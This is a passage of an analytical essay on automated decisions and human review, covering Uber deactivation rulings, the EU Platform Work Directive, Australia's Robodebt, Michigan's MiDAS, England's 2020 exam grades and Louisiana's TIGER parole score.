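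The Amsterdam Court of Appeal took a different view on 4 April 2023. Uber had deactivated four drivers for alleged fraud and told them that the decision was final. Three received no details of the allegations. Deactivation ended the drivers' contracts and their income from the app, which clearly affected them seriously, so the dispute was mainly about whether a person had made the decision.

Uber said that employees in Krakow had investigated each case by hand. The court found that Uber had not shown this review to be "much more than a purely symbolic act", according to TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling*. Uber had not made clear what qualifications or knowledge the employees had, or how they had influenced the outcome. It had no evidence that it had contacted three of the drivers or given them a chance to respond. WageIndicator's *April 2023* adds that the court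 had no figures on how often the team had spoken to a suspended driver before making a final decision.

The fourth driver lost because Uber had interviewed him before deactivating him, which the court considered enough to make real human involvement plausible. An interview is reasonable evidence of that, since it gives a reviewer information that the software doesn't have, but a reviewer can also hold one with no intention of changing the result. The share of fraud flags that the Krakow team rejected would have been better evidence. The court ruled on how Uber decided and what the company had to disclose, so its judgment doesn't establish whether any of the drivers had committed fraud.

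Two related rulings on the same day covered more than dismissal. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre lists the processes that the court treated as automated decisions: assigning rides, calculating prices, rating drivers, scoring them for fraud and deactivating them. The court considered the pricing system as a whole rather than single fares, which might each seem too small to affect anyone seriously. Uber applied the system to every trip, so its decisions together determined a driver's income.

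Uber and Ola therefore had to explain these systems. Metikoš (2023) writes in *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, a Dutch legal commentary, that the explanation had to include the factors the software used and their relative weight, in enough detail for a driver to understand the reasons for a decision. The court allowed companies to protect some trade secrets but not to withhold everything. In October 2023, after Uber failed to comply, a court ordered it to pay €584,000 in penalties and another €4,000 for each further day, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023).

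Metikoš criticises the court for limiting this right to decisions that software makes alone. A driver needs an explanation just as much when a person deactivates their account based on a fraud score. Under the court's reading, a company that adds genuine human review no longer has to explain the algorithm under this rule. Austria's data protection authority had interpreted the law more broadly in 2020.

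### Fines in the Netherlands and Italy

A separate complaint led to a much larger penalty. In 2020 the French human rights organisation Ligue des droits de l'Homme complained to the CNIL on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. The case passed to the Dutch authority because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam. In August 2026 the authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automated deactivations and for not telling drivers enough about them. Uber has since stopped the violations and has appealed, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

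The authority calculated the fine as a fraction of Uber's worldwide turnover, and such a fine can exceed the cost of many years of reviews even if few drivers complain. By contrast, under the cost model's objections, a few hundred drivers who each win a month's lost income would cost Uber far less than a review team. But the fine came six years after the complaint, and the appeal could reduce or overturn it.

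In 2021 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, fined Foodinho, the Italian subsidiary of the delivery company Glovo, €2.6 million. The Garante found that the company had not properly explained its scoring system to couriers or made sure the results were accurate. Couriers whom the algorithm excluded from jobs also had no proper way to ask for human intervention or contest the decision.

The Garante fined Foodinho another €5 million in November 2024. It had opened the investigation after a 26-year-old courier, Sebastian Galassi, died in a road accident in Florence in 2022. The day after the accident, Glovo sent him an automated message saying it had deactivated his account for breaking its terms. The repeat fine suggests that the first one did not get the company to put people in charge of these decisions.

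### The Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, requires a human to make any decision to suspend or dismiss a platform worker. Platforms can't avoid this rule by relying on a contract or the worker's consent, as they might under Article 22 of the GDPR. They must also tell workers how automated systems judge their performance, give written reasons for suspending or dismissing them, and review the decision on request. According to Haász (2026), in the Hungarian outlet 444, the directive prohibits platforms from processing data about workers' emotional or psychological state.

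Other provisions increase workers' power to object. If a platform controls the work, the law presumes that the worker is an employee unless the company proves otherwise. Platforms must also provide a private channel where workers can talk and organise, and must consult workers' representatives before changing their systems. Consultation is weaker than a German works council's veto, but it lets representatives object before a change affects anyone.

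EU directives take effect mainly through national laws, and governments had until 2 December 2026 to pass them. Haász reported that only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia met the deadline. Bulgaria, Sweden and the Czech Republic had adopted parts of the directive, while Germany and Denmark had not published a draft, according to Simet and Bacciarelli. About 43 million people in the EU work through platforms. Those in countries that missed the deadline still have their GDPR rights, but may have to spend years in court to enforce them.

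The directive's ban covers suspension and dismissal but still allows software to assign jobs and set pay. A platform could keep a driver's account open while offering so little work that the driver quits. The disclosure rules might help workers notice this, though it would be much harder to prove than a blocked account.

American rules depend on the city or state. The Seattle Office of Labor Standards' *App-Based Workers Guide to Deactivation Rights* (2025) explains how workers can challenge a decision under the city's deactivation law. Workers also have to show what deactivation cost them, and *FareShare* (2025) presents a tool that helps labour organisers estimate a driver's lost wages. In New York, a bill before the City Council in 2025 would have required companies to warn drivers before deactivating them and to prove they had good reason. It made an exception for "egregious misconduct",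 such as driving with a suspended licence, so platforms could still have removed the most dangerous drivers immediately.

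## Benefit debts and exam grades: automated decisions by governments

A driver whom Uber deactivates may still find work with Lyft, but someone who needs unemployment benefit can usually claim it from only one government, so claimants depend on complaints, appeals and the courts. Students who take national exams can't go elsewhere either, but they come from rich and poor families alike, and their parents and teachers can complain for them. Governments have let software make decisions about both groups. Australia and the US state of Michigan used it to claim money back from people who had received benefits, and England used it to set exam grades in 2020. England's government abandoned the grades within days, while Australia and Michigan pursued wrongful debts for years.

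### Robodebt: turning annual earnings into debts

Australia bases benefits on what a claimant earns each fortnight, but employers report earnings to the tax office for the whole year, or for whatever part of it they say the person worked. From 2004, the Department of Human Services, which ran the benefits agency Centrelink, compared these reports with what claimants had declared. The comparison produced roughly 300,000 discrepancies a year, according to *Centrelink’s automated debt raising and recovery system* (Glenn, 2017), an investigation led by the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman. Staff investigated the riskiest 20,000. A compliance officer contacted the claimant and, if necessary, required the employer to supply payroll records. Officers could spread annual earnings evenly across the year only after trying every other way to find the real fortnightly figures.

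The scheme that became known as Robodebt made that last resort routine. Staff began applying the new approach by hand in July 2015, and the automated system was in full use from September 2016. It worked like this:

1. The software found a discrepancy and sent a letter to the claimant's online account or last known address.
2. The claimant had 21 days to go online and confirm or correct the employer's figure. The software sent a reminder to anyone who didn't.
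3. If the claimant still didn't respond, or left gaps, the software divided the employer's figure evenly among the fortnights in the period that the employer had reported.
4. It used these averages to recalculate the benefit for each fortnight, counted any excess as an overpayment, and often added a 10% "recovery fee".
5. It sent a debt notice. The department could then deduct money from current benefits, take tax refunds or call in debt collectors.

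Suppose a claimant earned $26,000 in the first half of a year, or $2,000 a fortnight, then lost her job and lived on benefits for the second half, correctly declaring that she was earning nothing. If her employer reported the $26,000 as a full year's pay, the software divided it by 26 and treated her as earning $1,000 every fortnight, including the 13 when she had no work.

In a simplified example, her benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for each dollar she earns above $100. Earnings of $1,000 in a fortnight would reduce it by $450. Over 13 fortnights the software would calculate an overpayment of $5,850, and the fee would raise the debt to $6,435, although she owed nothing.

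Averaging income works for someone with the same pay all year, but it fails for people without standard full-time hours, according to a summary published by Austaxpolicy of an expert report for the royal commission on Robodebt. Students are especially likely to get wrong results because the academic and tax years don't coincide.

A claimant could prevent all this by entering her real fortnightly earnings, but the department had made that difficult. The royal commission's overview, reproduced in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* on the legal blog barnoldlaw (2023), describes the obstacles. Staff deliberately left the compliance team's phone number off the letters to push people online. The debts went back as much as five years, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months. Some claimants logged on and confirmed their annual total, which was correct,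 without being warned that the software would then average it. By late January 2017 the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, 76% of those who had gone through the online system.

The software acted subject to appeal, the third of the four steps of authority. Even that description overstated the protection for a former claimant who had moved house, because they might first learn of the debt from a debt collector.

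The department also ran a pilot in 2015, and was somewhat reassured by an appeal rate of about 2%. According to Glenn, reviewers had finished eight of the 45 appeals when the department reported, and had changed the result in seven, mostly by small amounts. Eight cases are too few to estimate an error rate, but they show why a low appeal rate is poor evidence of accuracy.

The department kept almost everyone it had marked as vulnerable out of the automated process and promised them help from staff. This counts against the review version of the hypothesis, in which deployers drop human review first for those least able to object. However, the protection depended on the department knowing who was vulnerable, and Glenn recommended extending it to more homeless people. The faulty rule was also in use before automation. In the year from July 2015, compliance officers averaged earnings by hand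 in a programme covering 100,000 discrepancies. Automation let the department plan about 783,000 reviews in 2016–17, almost 40 times as many as under the old process.

### Why Robodebt lasted until 2019

In late 2014, before the scheme started, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for benefits policy, warned officials that averaging might be inconsistent with the law. The proposal that went to Cabinet in March 2015 didn't mention averaging and stated that no new legislation was needed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), which investigated six people referred by the royal commission, found that Mark Withnell, a senior Human Services official, had intentionally misled Social Services during the proposal's drafting.

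In December 2016 and January 2017 the Australian press ran many stories about wrong debts. Glenn's investigation could have ended the scheme then. He criticised the letters, the website and the automatic fee, but concluded that the debts were accurate given the information the department had. But the department had stopped collecting the information that would have shown the debts were wrong. Glenn had also received a misleading account of the legal advice. The National Anti-Corruption Commission found that Serena Wilson, a senior official at Social Services, had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's office. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four people. It didn't refer Withnell or Wilson to prosecutors, because key admissions were inadmissible in a criminal trial.

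Ministers cited the Ombudsman's report against their critics for the next two years. Some claimants challenged their debts at the Administrative Appeals Tribunal and won, because the tribunal found that averaging couldn't prove what anyone had earned. The department corrected those claimants' debts but kept using averaging for everyone else. The tribunal didn't publish decisions at this level, so other claimants had little chance of learning about them.

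Each successful appeal cost the department little more than one debt. Wrong debts brought in money whenever people paid them, so the government's own loss per error, D in the earlier cost model, was negative, as it is for an insurer that wrongly refuses a claim. The government expected its package of benefit measures to save $1.7 billion over five years, mostly from Robodebt.

The scheme also continued after an outside law firm gave the government a draft opinion in August 2018 that averaging was unlawful. Officials left the opinion as a draft. The following year two people challenged their debts in the Federal Court. In the first case the department recalculated the debt as zero, hoping to end the case without a ruling. Before the second case finished, the Solicitor-General, the government's most senior legal adviser, also concluded that averaging alone couldn't establish a debt. On 19 November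 2019 the government announced that it would stop raising debts on that basis.

In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, Justice Beach (2026) of the Federal Court put the unlawful debts at $1.763 billion or more, claimed from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about $751 million from 381,000 of them, which it agreed in 2020 to repay. The system was meant to reduce human work, but the department had to hire many temporary staff to handle enquiries about it, which is partly why the savings never reached the forecast.

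The royal commission reported in July 2023 and called Robodebt "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". It also revealed documents that claimants' lawyers hadn't seen when they settled a class action for $112 million in 2021. Some claimants used these documents to reopen the case. In June 2026 Beach approved a second settlement worth up to $548.5 million, including $475 million in compensation. SBS (2026) reported that about 125,000 people had registered for it. After the litigation funder's $35 million commission, the compensation averages about $3,500 per person. The last payments are due in July 2028, 13 years after the scheme began.

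### Fraud findings in Michigan and the Netherlands

Michigan's software went further than Robodebt, because it accused people of fraud. The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, began deciding unemployment fraud cases in October 2013. Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reports that it had flagged 53,633 cases by mid-2015, and that the state reviewed some of these and found 93% of the fraud findings were wrong. Route Fifty's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) gives the number reviewed as 22,000. According to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*, the error rate applies to findings that nobody had checked, so it may not hold for cases that staff examined.

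The state demanded roughly five times what people had received in benefits, Route Fifty reported. MiDAS also searched claims going back to 2007, and by the time it accused them, some people had long since found work. Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) describes state audits in which only 8% of appealed fraud findings were upheld. The agency had also failed to give people proper notice in 2014, which kept them from appealing in time.

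In autumn 2015, about two years after MiDAS began deciding fraud cases, the agency said employees would start double-checking the system's findings (FOX 17, *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings*, 2016). Claimants sued in 2015, and the state contested their right to damages until the Michigan Supreme Court ruled for them in 2022 (Michigan Public, 2022). The state then settled for $20 million over what the Michigan Attorney General's *Settlement of civil rights class action alleging false accusations of unemployment fraud* (2022) describes as false accusations and the seizure of property without due process. A judge gave final approval in January 2024. About 8,100 of some 40,000 accused people were eligible, according to a news report in the AI Incident Database, because the settlement covered only those whose pay or other assets the state had seized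 on or after 9 March 2015.

Michigan had other reasons to automate besides having weak claimants. The University of Michigan's Ford School (2024) notes that unemployment had peaked at 15.3% after the 2008 financial crisis, and that the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010. An agency with that many claims and that much debt would want to save on staff whoever the claimants were. But its financial problems don't explain why it imposed large penalties without checking the findings, since staff could have reviewed only the cases the software flagged for possible fraud.

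In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, officials kept the final decision. The tax authority's risk model scored applications for childcare benefit by how likely they were to be inaccurate, and officials made further checks on parents with high scores. Low incomes raised the score from at least March 2016 (NL Times' *People with low incomes under extra scrutiny at Tax Service*, 2021). The Netherlands Institute for Human Rights found that parents of foreign descent were up to twice as likely as others to face checks or enforcement (NL Times' *Ethnically diverse parents targeted far more often*, 2022). Officials then suspended benefits and demanded repayments that sometimes ran to six figures (OpenGlobalRights' *Hollow rights victories?*). Tens of thousands of parents, mostly on low incomes, were falsely accused, according to Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent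 wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021). The scandal brought down the Dutch government in January 2021. The model influenced whom officials investigated but didn't set the repayment demands, so the affair is stronger evidence that weak groups fare badly under harsh officials than that they are the first to lose human decision-makers.

### England's exam grades in 2020

In March 2020 the British government cancelled that summer's exams in England because of the pandemic, including A-levels, which largely determine who gets into which university. The exam regulator, Ofqual, asked teachers to estimate the grade each student would probably have got in each subject, and to rank the students. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) explains why the regulator didn't just use the teachers' grades. Those grades would have raised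 the share of A-level entries with the top grade, A*, from 7.7% to 13.9% in a single year. Teachers at some schools had also been more generous than those at others, which would have been unfair to students with stricter teachers.

Ofqual's statistical model therefore predicted how many of each grade a school should receive in each subject. It started from the school's past results in that subject and adjusted them if the current students had done better or worse in earlier exams than previous years' students had. The teachers' ranking determined who got which grade.

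For example, a school might have 20 history students and past results in the subject of 10% A, 30% B, 40% C and 20% D. If this year's students had earlier results similar to those of previous years' students, the top two in the ranking would get an A, the next six a B, the next eight a C and the last four a D. A teacher who thought five students deserved an A could decide only their order, and those ranked third to fifth would get a B. An exceptional student could lose a top grade because nobody at their school had earned one before.

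Ofqual made an exception for small classes, because no statistical model can reliably predict results for a handful of people. If a school had fewer than 15 students in a subject, counting both current and past students, the model gave more weight to the teachers' grades, and it relied on them for the smallest groups. Teachers' grades were generous on average, so students in small classes tended to benefit. Because private schools often have smaller classes, the exception appeared to favour the rich.

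Ofqual's figures on social class are less one-sided. *Annex Q* (2020) compares teachers' grades with the calculated ones and finds that the adjustments were similar overall for richer and poorer students. They were larger for better-off students at A and A*, and for poorer students at lower grades. These averages don't rule out unfair results for a gifted student at a weak school, but they suggest that privileged families also had good reason to complain.

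Students received their A-level grades on 13 August. According to press reports at the time, almost 40% were lower than the teachers' grades. Ofqual stressed that 96.4% of the calculated grades were within one grade of the teacher's. Both figures can be right because most of the reductions were by a single grade, which was enough for some students to lose their university place.

The model had full decision authority over these grades, since exam boards issued them without a person approving each one. Students could retake exams in the autumn, but that was too late for most courses starting that year. On 17 August, after student protests, the government and Ofqual gave in. Each student would get the higher of the teacher's grade and the calculated one. Ofqual's *Summer 2020 results analysis* (2020) applies this rule to the final results. Ofqual conceded in *An evaluation of centre assessment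 grades from summer 2020* that the standardisation "did not command public confidence".

### Four days and four years

| System | First decisions | Change of course | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | July 2015 | November 2019: the government stops basing debts on averaging alone | 4 years 4 months |
| MiDAS | October 2013 | Autumn 2015: the agency says staff will check fraud findings | About 2 years |
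| English exam grades | 13 August 2020 | 17 August 2020: students keep the teacher's grade if it is higher | 4 days |

Robodebt lasted about 400 times as long as the exam grades. Power may be part of the reason, since the exam algorithm affected the children of doctors, lawyers and members of parliament, while Robodebt mostly affected people with little money. The cases also differ in several other ways that would make a government reverse the exam grades faster.

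England released all its A-level results on the same morning, so everyone affected could compare results and protest together. Centrelink sent about 20,000 Robodebt letters a week, to people who didn't know each other. Students also expected a particular grade, and their teachers knew what they had recommended. Robodebt notices didn't explain how the software had calculated the debt, and few people could remember what they had earned in a particular fortnight four years earlier.

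These differences help explain how quickly people noticed a problem, but in Australia most of the delay came after that. Newspapers were reporting demonstrably wrong debts about three months after the full automated system started, and the government kept averaging for almost three more years.

The university deadline is a stronger rival explanation. Universities were filling their places that same week, so even a month-long review would have come too late for many students. The English government also had an alternative, because teachers had already submitted a grade for every student. Switching to those grades meant higher results than Ofqual wanted and more students for universities to take, but the government didn't have to refund any money. Australia had no deadline, and ending Robodebt meant abandoning savings already included in its budget and admitting that it might owe refunds to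 hundreds of thousands of people.

The three cases differ in too many ways to show how much of the gap comes from power. A fairer comparison would be a tax office that used the same kind of averaging to demand money from well-off taxpayers, with letters spread over months and no deadline. Australian law offers a small piece of evidence. In 2016 parliament removed the six-year limit on recovering benefit debts. The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommended restoring it because the commissioner, Catherine Holmes, saw no reason to treat benefit recipients differently from other debtors. The law itself had given the weaker group less protection, which differences in timing or deadlines can't explain.

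The deadline and the teachers' grades probably explain why England withdrew its calculated grades in days rather than weeks or months. The debtors' lack of power better explains Australia's conduct after January 2017, when ministers knew about the wrong debts and attacked the people complaining about them. But the financial motive still matters, and a government might have defended a profitable scheme for some time even against stronger opponents.

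The exam case does not support the arrival version of the hypothesis, in which software comes first to the weak. Because there were no exams to mark, software gained authority over almost every A-level student in England at once. Poorer students also benefited from being in the same system as richer ones. No English family could easily buy its way out of the algorithm that summer, so the most influential parents had to fight for a change that helped everyone. In Hirschman's example of the Nigerian railways, by contrast, the most demanding customers switched to trucks instead of pressing for better service.

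### Automation in benefit agencies since 2025

Australia's government responded to the royal commission by agreeing to consider a law on automated decisions and a body to audit them, according to iTnews' *Gov considers automated decision-making laws*. An opinion article in The New Daily (2026) said in April that nothing had changed. It also said that people can ask for a review of some current automated assessments, but the reviewer, even at the tribunal, can only order the system to assess them again. If that is accurate, this appeal is weaker than under Robodebt, when a tribunal member could set aside a debt.

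More reassuringly, the Department of Social Services said in a statement dated January 2026 that it doesn't use AI for activities that significantly affect individuals and that a person checks every output, according to APS AI Tracker's *Department of Social Services*. This commitment covers only one department, and its scope depends on what the department counts as AI. The royal commission found that Robodebt ran on rigid business rules, as iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body* reported, so a similar system might fall outside the commitment. Terry Carney, a legal scholar whose article criticising averaging had influenced a 2018 tribunal ruling, argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms protect individual rights better but do little about the structural causes of such failures.

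Elsewhere, agencies are expanding automation. Michigan is bringing AI into its decisions on food aid, partly to reduce errors, Route Fifty reported in March 2026. In New Zealand, the Public Service Association, the union for public servants, warns that the benefits ministry is speeding up its use of automated decisions while cutting staff. The union's *Rushed law changes, and automated decision-making on top of job cuts* (2026) cites recent cases of wrongly suspended payments, but the union says people, not software, processed the law change that caused them. The union also has an interest in preventing job cuts. In the Netherlands, a commission called in May 2026 for a halt to data-driven fraud profiling because of the risk of discrimination, NL Times reported.

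South Africa has gone further, using software to vet applications for a grant it introduced in May 2020 for people in severe financial distress. A think tank, the Institute for Economic Justice, and the campaign group #PayTheGrants challenged this in the High Court, which found the automated vetting unconstitutional and invalid, according to Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026). The applicants were poor, but organisations with lawyers could bring one case on behalf of them all. The government appealed, and by August 2026 the Supreme Court of Appeal had not yet heard the case.

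## Prisoners: a risk score that decides who may seek parole

Prisoners have less power to object than anyone else in the eight cases. They can't leave, and the US Supreme Court held in 1979 that they have no constitutional right to release before their sentence ends. Parole lets some of them serve the rest of a sentence outside prison under supervision, usually after a hearing before a parole board. Their lack of power is probably not enough on its own to bring about automation, because formulas for predicting who will reoffend have existed since the 1920s and parole boards have generally treated them as advice. In 2024 Louisiana began using one to decide who gets a hearing.

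### A century of advisory scores

In 1928 the Chicago sociologist Ernest Burgess published a study of 3,000 men whom Illinois had paroled. He compared 21 facts about each man, such as his work record, with whether he had kept to the terms of his parole. A prisoner then received one point for each fact about him that went with a better-than-average parole record, and a clerk could add up the points by hand. Life insurers had been rating people statistically long before this, using mortality tables to price policies for people with money.

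The Congressional Research Service's *Risk and Needs Assessment* (2015) distinguishes static risk factors, which don't change, from dynamic ones, which can. The CSG Justice Center's *Risk Instruments Guide* (2020) places the Salient Factor Score, which federal parole officials adopted in the 1970s, in a generation of tools that relied mainly on static factors such as age and criminal history. Later tools added dynamic factors. The guide also reports that unstructured personal judgement isn't particularly accurate, which is a good reason to use scores.

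The best-known ruling on how much a decision may rely on a risk score is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Eric Loomis had scored as high risk on all three charts of COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, and he argued that the judge's use of the scores at sentencing violated his right to due process. The court ruled against him because the judge had independent reasons for the sentence, but it said a COMPAS score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or how severe the sentence is. According to the opinion, published on FindLaw, COMPAS compares a person with a similar group and doesn't predict how likely that individual is to reoffend.

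A risk score can strongly influence a sentence even when it is only advice. The law professor Christopher Slobogin told ProPublica, an American investigative newsroom, that a high score will make a judge much less likely to give the minimum sentence, whatever warnings come with it.

*Loomis* is about sentencing and binds only Wisconsin's courts, but most parole boards treat scores similarly. Wang's *Parole in Perspective* (2025) examines the rules in 35 states that still hold discretionary parole hearings. Most boards look at a risk score at some point, and they often depart from it, usually to keep people in prison. In Alabama and West Virginia, boards granted parole far less often than their own guidelines recommended. Hawaii gives the score more force, but in the prisoner's favour. Its board must release anyone the tool rates as low risk, unless an exception applies or the board shows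 good cause to refuse.

### How TIGER rates a prisoner

Louisiana's tool is called TIGER, short for Targeted Interventions to Greater Enhance Re-entry. The state's corrections department and researchers at Louisiana State University (LSU) built it with a $1.75 million federal grant, as part of an effort to reduce prison populations. In an April 2025 investigation by ProPublica and Verite News, Keith Nordyke, a lawyer who helped create TIGER, said it was meant to find the prisoners most likely to reoffend so that prisons could give them counselling, therapy and job training.

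According to LSU's *Justice Reinvestment* (2021), TIGER's developers used 15 years of data on more than 100,000 people released from the state's prisons. TIGER replaced a 13-question tool that was 62% accurate. Ed Shihadeh, a sociologist and TIGER's other creator, described that as "about a coin flip". LSU put TIGER's accuracy at 80% or more. If that means the share of correct predictions, TIGER is wrong for up to one person in five.

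LSU also described new versions, one for men and one for women, that use logistic regression, a standard statistical method much older than modern AI. The formula adds up a weight for each fact about a person and converts the total, z, into a probability of 1/(1 + e^−z). As an example with invented weights, suppose everyone starts at −2, an arrest before the age of 18 adds 0.8, and a past parole violation adds 1. A man with the early arrest but no violation has a total of −1.2 and a predicted risk of 23%. With the violation, his total is −0.2 and his risk is 45%. If "low risk" ended at 30%, one violation from decades ago would take him out of that category.

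TIGER's inputs include the prisoner's crimes, work history, age at first arrest, any marijuana-related convictions and any earlier parole revocations. A prisoner can't change most of these, and none of them reflects what he has done in prison to rehabilitate himself. Megan Stevenson, an economist at the University of Virginia School of Law, told ProPublica that counting work history penalises people from poor areas with fewer jobs. She also said counting drug convictions penalises Black people, who use drugs at about the same rate as white people but are arrested more often.

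At first TIGER helped prisoners get out. Most scored towards the low-risk end, whereas the old tool had rated most as medium risk. Andrew Hundley, who was sentenced to life without parole at 15, won release in 2016 partly because of a low score that the developers calculated for his hearing. Every prisoner in the state has had a score since 2018.

### From advice to a bar

Before the Louisiana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 5* (2024) took effect, a low-risk rating reduced the number of votes a prisoner needed for parole. Since 1 August 2024, he has needed both the rating and a unanimous vote.

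| TIGER rating | Before August 2024 | Since August 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A majority vote could be enough if the prisoner met other conditions | Unanimous vote, plus stricter conditions |
| Moderate or high | Unanimous vote | No parole |

The current statute, the Louisiana Legislature's *RS 15:574.2*, requires a low-risk rating from a "validated" tool that the corrections secretary has approved, but it doesn't name TIGER or define low risk. Changing the cutoff between low and moderate risk could therefore make thousands of people eligible or ineligible for parole without a vote in the legislature.

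About 13,000 people, nearly half of the state's prisoners, had moderate or high ratings when ProPublica investigated, although some of them weren't eligible for parole anyway. Calvin Alexander, a nearly blind 70-year-old in a wheelchair, was more than halfway through a 20-year sentence for drug offences and expected a parole hearing in September 2024. He had taken anger management classes, learned a trade and enrolled in drug treatment. Two months before the hearing, prison officials wrote to tell him he was no longer eligible because TIGER rated him a moderate risk. Parole violations weigh heavily in the score, and he had once violated parole, in connection with a 1994 conviction, by drinking and staying out after curfew. Officials told him he could do nothing to change his score.

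For prisoners like Alexander, the system acts with no practical appeal, which is the fourth step of authority. People still decide the cases of prisoners with a low rating. The software can refuse parole but never grant it, so only mistaken low ratings get a human check.

In 2021 the board heard the case of Alonzo Allen, who had the same moderate rating as Alexander and a similar criminal history. His warden praised his efforts to overcome addiction, and a board member asked whether the score might be wrong. The board voted unanimously to release him, and almost four years later he was sober and driving trucks full time. A moderate rating implies that many people in the group will stay out of trouble, so one success doesn't prove the score wrong. But if 40 out of 100 would reoffend, refusing all 100 a hearing keeps in prison 60 people who wouldn't. A board can't identify all 60 either, but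 it can consider evidence that the formula leaves out.

Some board members had refused everyone with a moderate or high score even before the law required it, so TIGER already had effective authority in the cases those members heard.

### How much of the fall in parole is due to the score

A later ProPublica analysis found that the board paroled 185 people in Governor Jeff Landry's first two years, compared with 858 in the two years before he took office in January 2024. The number of hearings fell from 1,785 to 714, and the share of applicants who won parole fell from about half to just over a quarter. The fall in hearings alone would have cut the number of people paroled to about 340, and the fall in the success rate alone would have cut it to about 460.

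TIGER probably didn't cause the lower success rate, since removing riskier applicants should leave the board with easier cases and raise the rate. But Landry had appointed five of the seven members, and a single vote could now block a release. Tyrone Charles, arrested for armed robbery at 20, asked for parole at 53. Steve Prator, who had been the local police chief when his detectives investigated the robbery, cast the only vote against him.

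TIGER is only one reason for the drop in hearings. Under the new law, prisoners need a clean disciplinary record for three years instead of one. The decline also began before Landry took office. The Louisiana Department of Public Safety and Corrections' *Louisiana's Justice Reinvestment Reforms 2025 Annual Performance Report* (2026) counts 1,682 hearings in 2019 and 763 in 2023. The board's director, Francis Abbott, says hearings fell because a 2017 reform had made more people eligible and the board had dealt with most of them by then. Between August and mid-December 2024, the board cancelled at least 70 hearings because of risk scores, but that figure leaves out prisoners who never got a hearing date because of their score.

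Even before the law, only 342 of the state's 13,075 releases in 2023 came through parole hearings. Most people left early through credits for good behaviour. The score therefore affects far fewer releases than the figure of 13,000 suggests, though a hearing may be the best hope for someone serving a very long sentence.

### The state's reasons and the legal doubts

The bill's sponsor, Senator Patrick McMath, argued that hopeless applications were crowding out the prisoners who most deserved release, and said he wanted the system to run more efficiently. The board's workload doesn't support the claim about crowding, since hearings had fallen by 40% between 2016 and 2023, to about 15 a week for a full-time board of seven. Refusing parole is also expensive, because a year in a state prison costs about $37,000 per person, compared with $2,200 for parole supervision. *Louisiana’s Tough-on-Crime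 Policies Stand to Cost Taxpayers Millions More* (Webster, Maldonado and Alcantara, 2026) reported that Landry was asking for a corrections budget of $798 million, 9% above the 2024 level after inflation. Other new sentencing laws contributed to that increase, but cheaper decisions clearly weren't the main appeal of the score.

Landry argued that early release put violent criminals back into neighbourhoods and insulted their victims. State figures show that 22.2% of people released on parole returned to prison within five years, compared with 40.3% of those who served their full sentence. Parole may not have caused the difference, since the board chose people it considered safe. But the figures suggest that the board chose fairly well when it could still release people with moderate risk scores.

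Politicians nevertheless have a reason to prefer wrongful refusals to wrongful releases. A parolee who commits a violent crime makes the news, but nobody can identify a prisoner who would not have reoffended if released. In the earlier cost model, the deployer's loss from a wrongful refusal is mostly the cost of imprisonment, which taxpayers pay, and an objection has almost no chance of succeeding.

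The law's weakest point may be that it applies to people who committed their crimes before it existed. The US Constitution forbids laws that increase a punishment retroactively, and Sonja Starr, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told ProPublica that tying parole to a score prisoners can't lower appears to do that. Clarke describes a similar dispute in *Change in Texas Parole Law May Be Ex Post Facto Violation*, where a federal appeals court whose rulings also cover Louisiana held that Texas may have violated the ban by applying a tougher voting rule to existing prisoners. ProPublica's investigations mention no lawsuit testing this argument against TIGER. Louisiana's legislature amended the parole statute twice in 2025 and kept the low-risk condition, which was still in force in July 2026.

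### Why Louisiana and not other states

Prisoners have little power in any state, but seven criminal justice experts told ProPublica that only Louisiana uses risk scores to automatically bar large parts of its prison population from seeking parole. Better technology doesn't explain the difference. The parole board had already been consulting TIGER scores for six years, and the law gave the scores more authority without requiring any improvement in the tool. Louisiana had a score on file for every prisoner, which made the new rule easy to apply, but many other states also score their prisoners.

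Louisiana also had a governor who had campaigned against early release and a legislature ready to support him. LegiScan's *Roll Call* (2024) records a Senate vote of 28 to 11, with every Republican in favour and every Democrat against. Landry signed the bill 12 days later. Prisoners had nothing like a works council to block the change, and their allies had too few votes to stop it.

A government can cut releases without an algorithm, however. In the same session, Louisiana abolished parole for nearly everyone who committed a crime after 1 August 2024. It was the 17th state to end discretionary parole since 1976 (Sanders, 2024, *An Act of Regression*). Abolishing parole for people already in prison would have been open to an obvious constitutional challenge. Requiring a low risk score kept parole available to them in principle but put it out of reach for thousands. That may be why the state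 used software for existing prisoners and a plain ban for new ones, although McMath gave efficiency as his reason.

The state has also set the score aside to allow deportations. In August 2025 the board considered prisoners for parole so that the federal government could deport them, and ProPublica reported that the board didn't have to apply the low-risk rule or the three-year disciplinary rule. Abbott said that parole for deportation was fundamentally different from releasing someone into the community.

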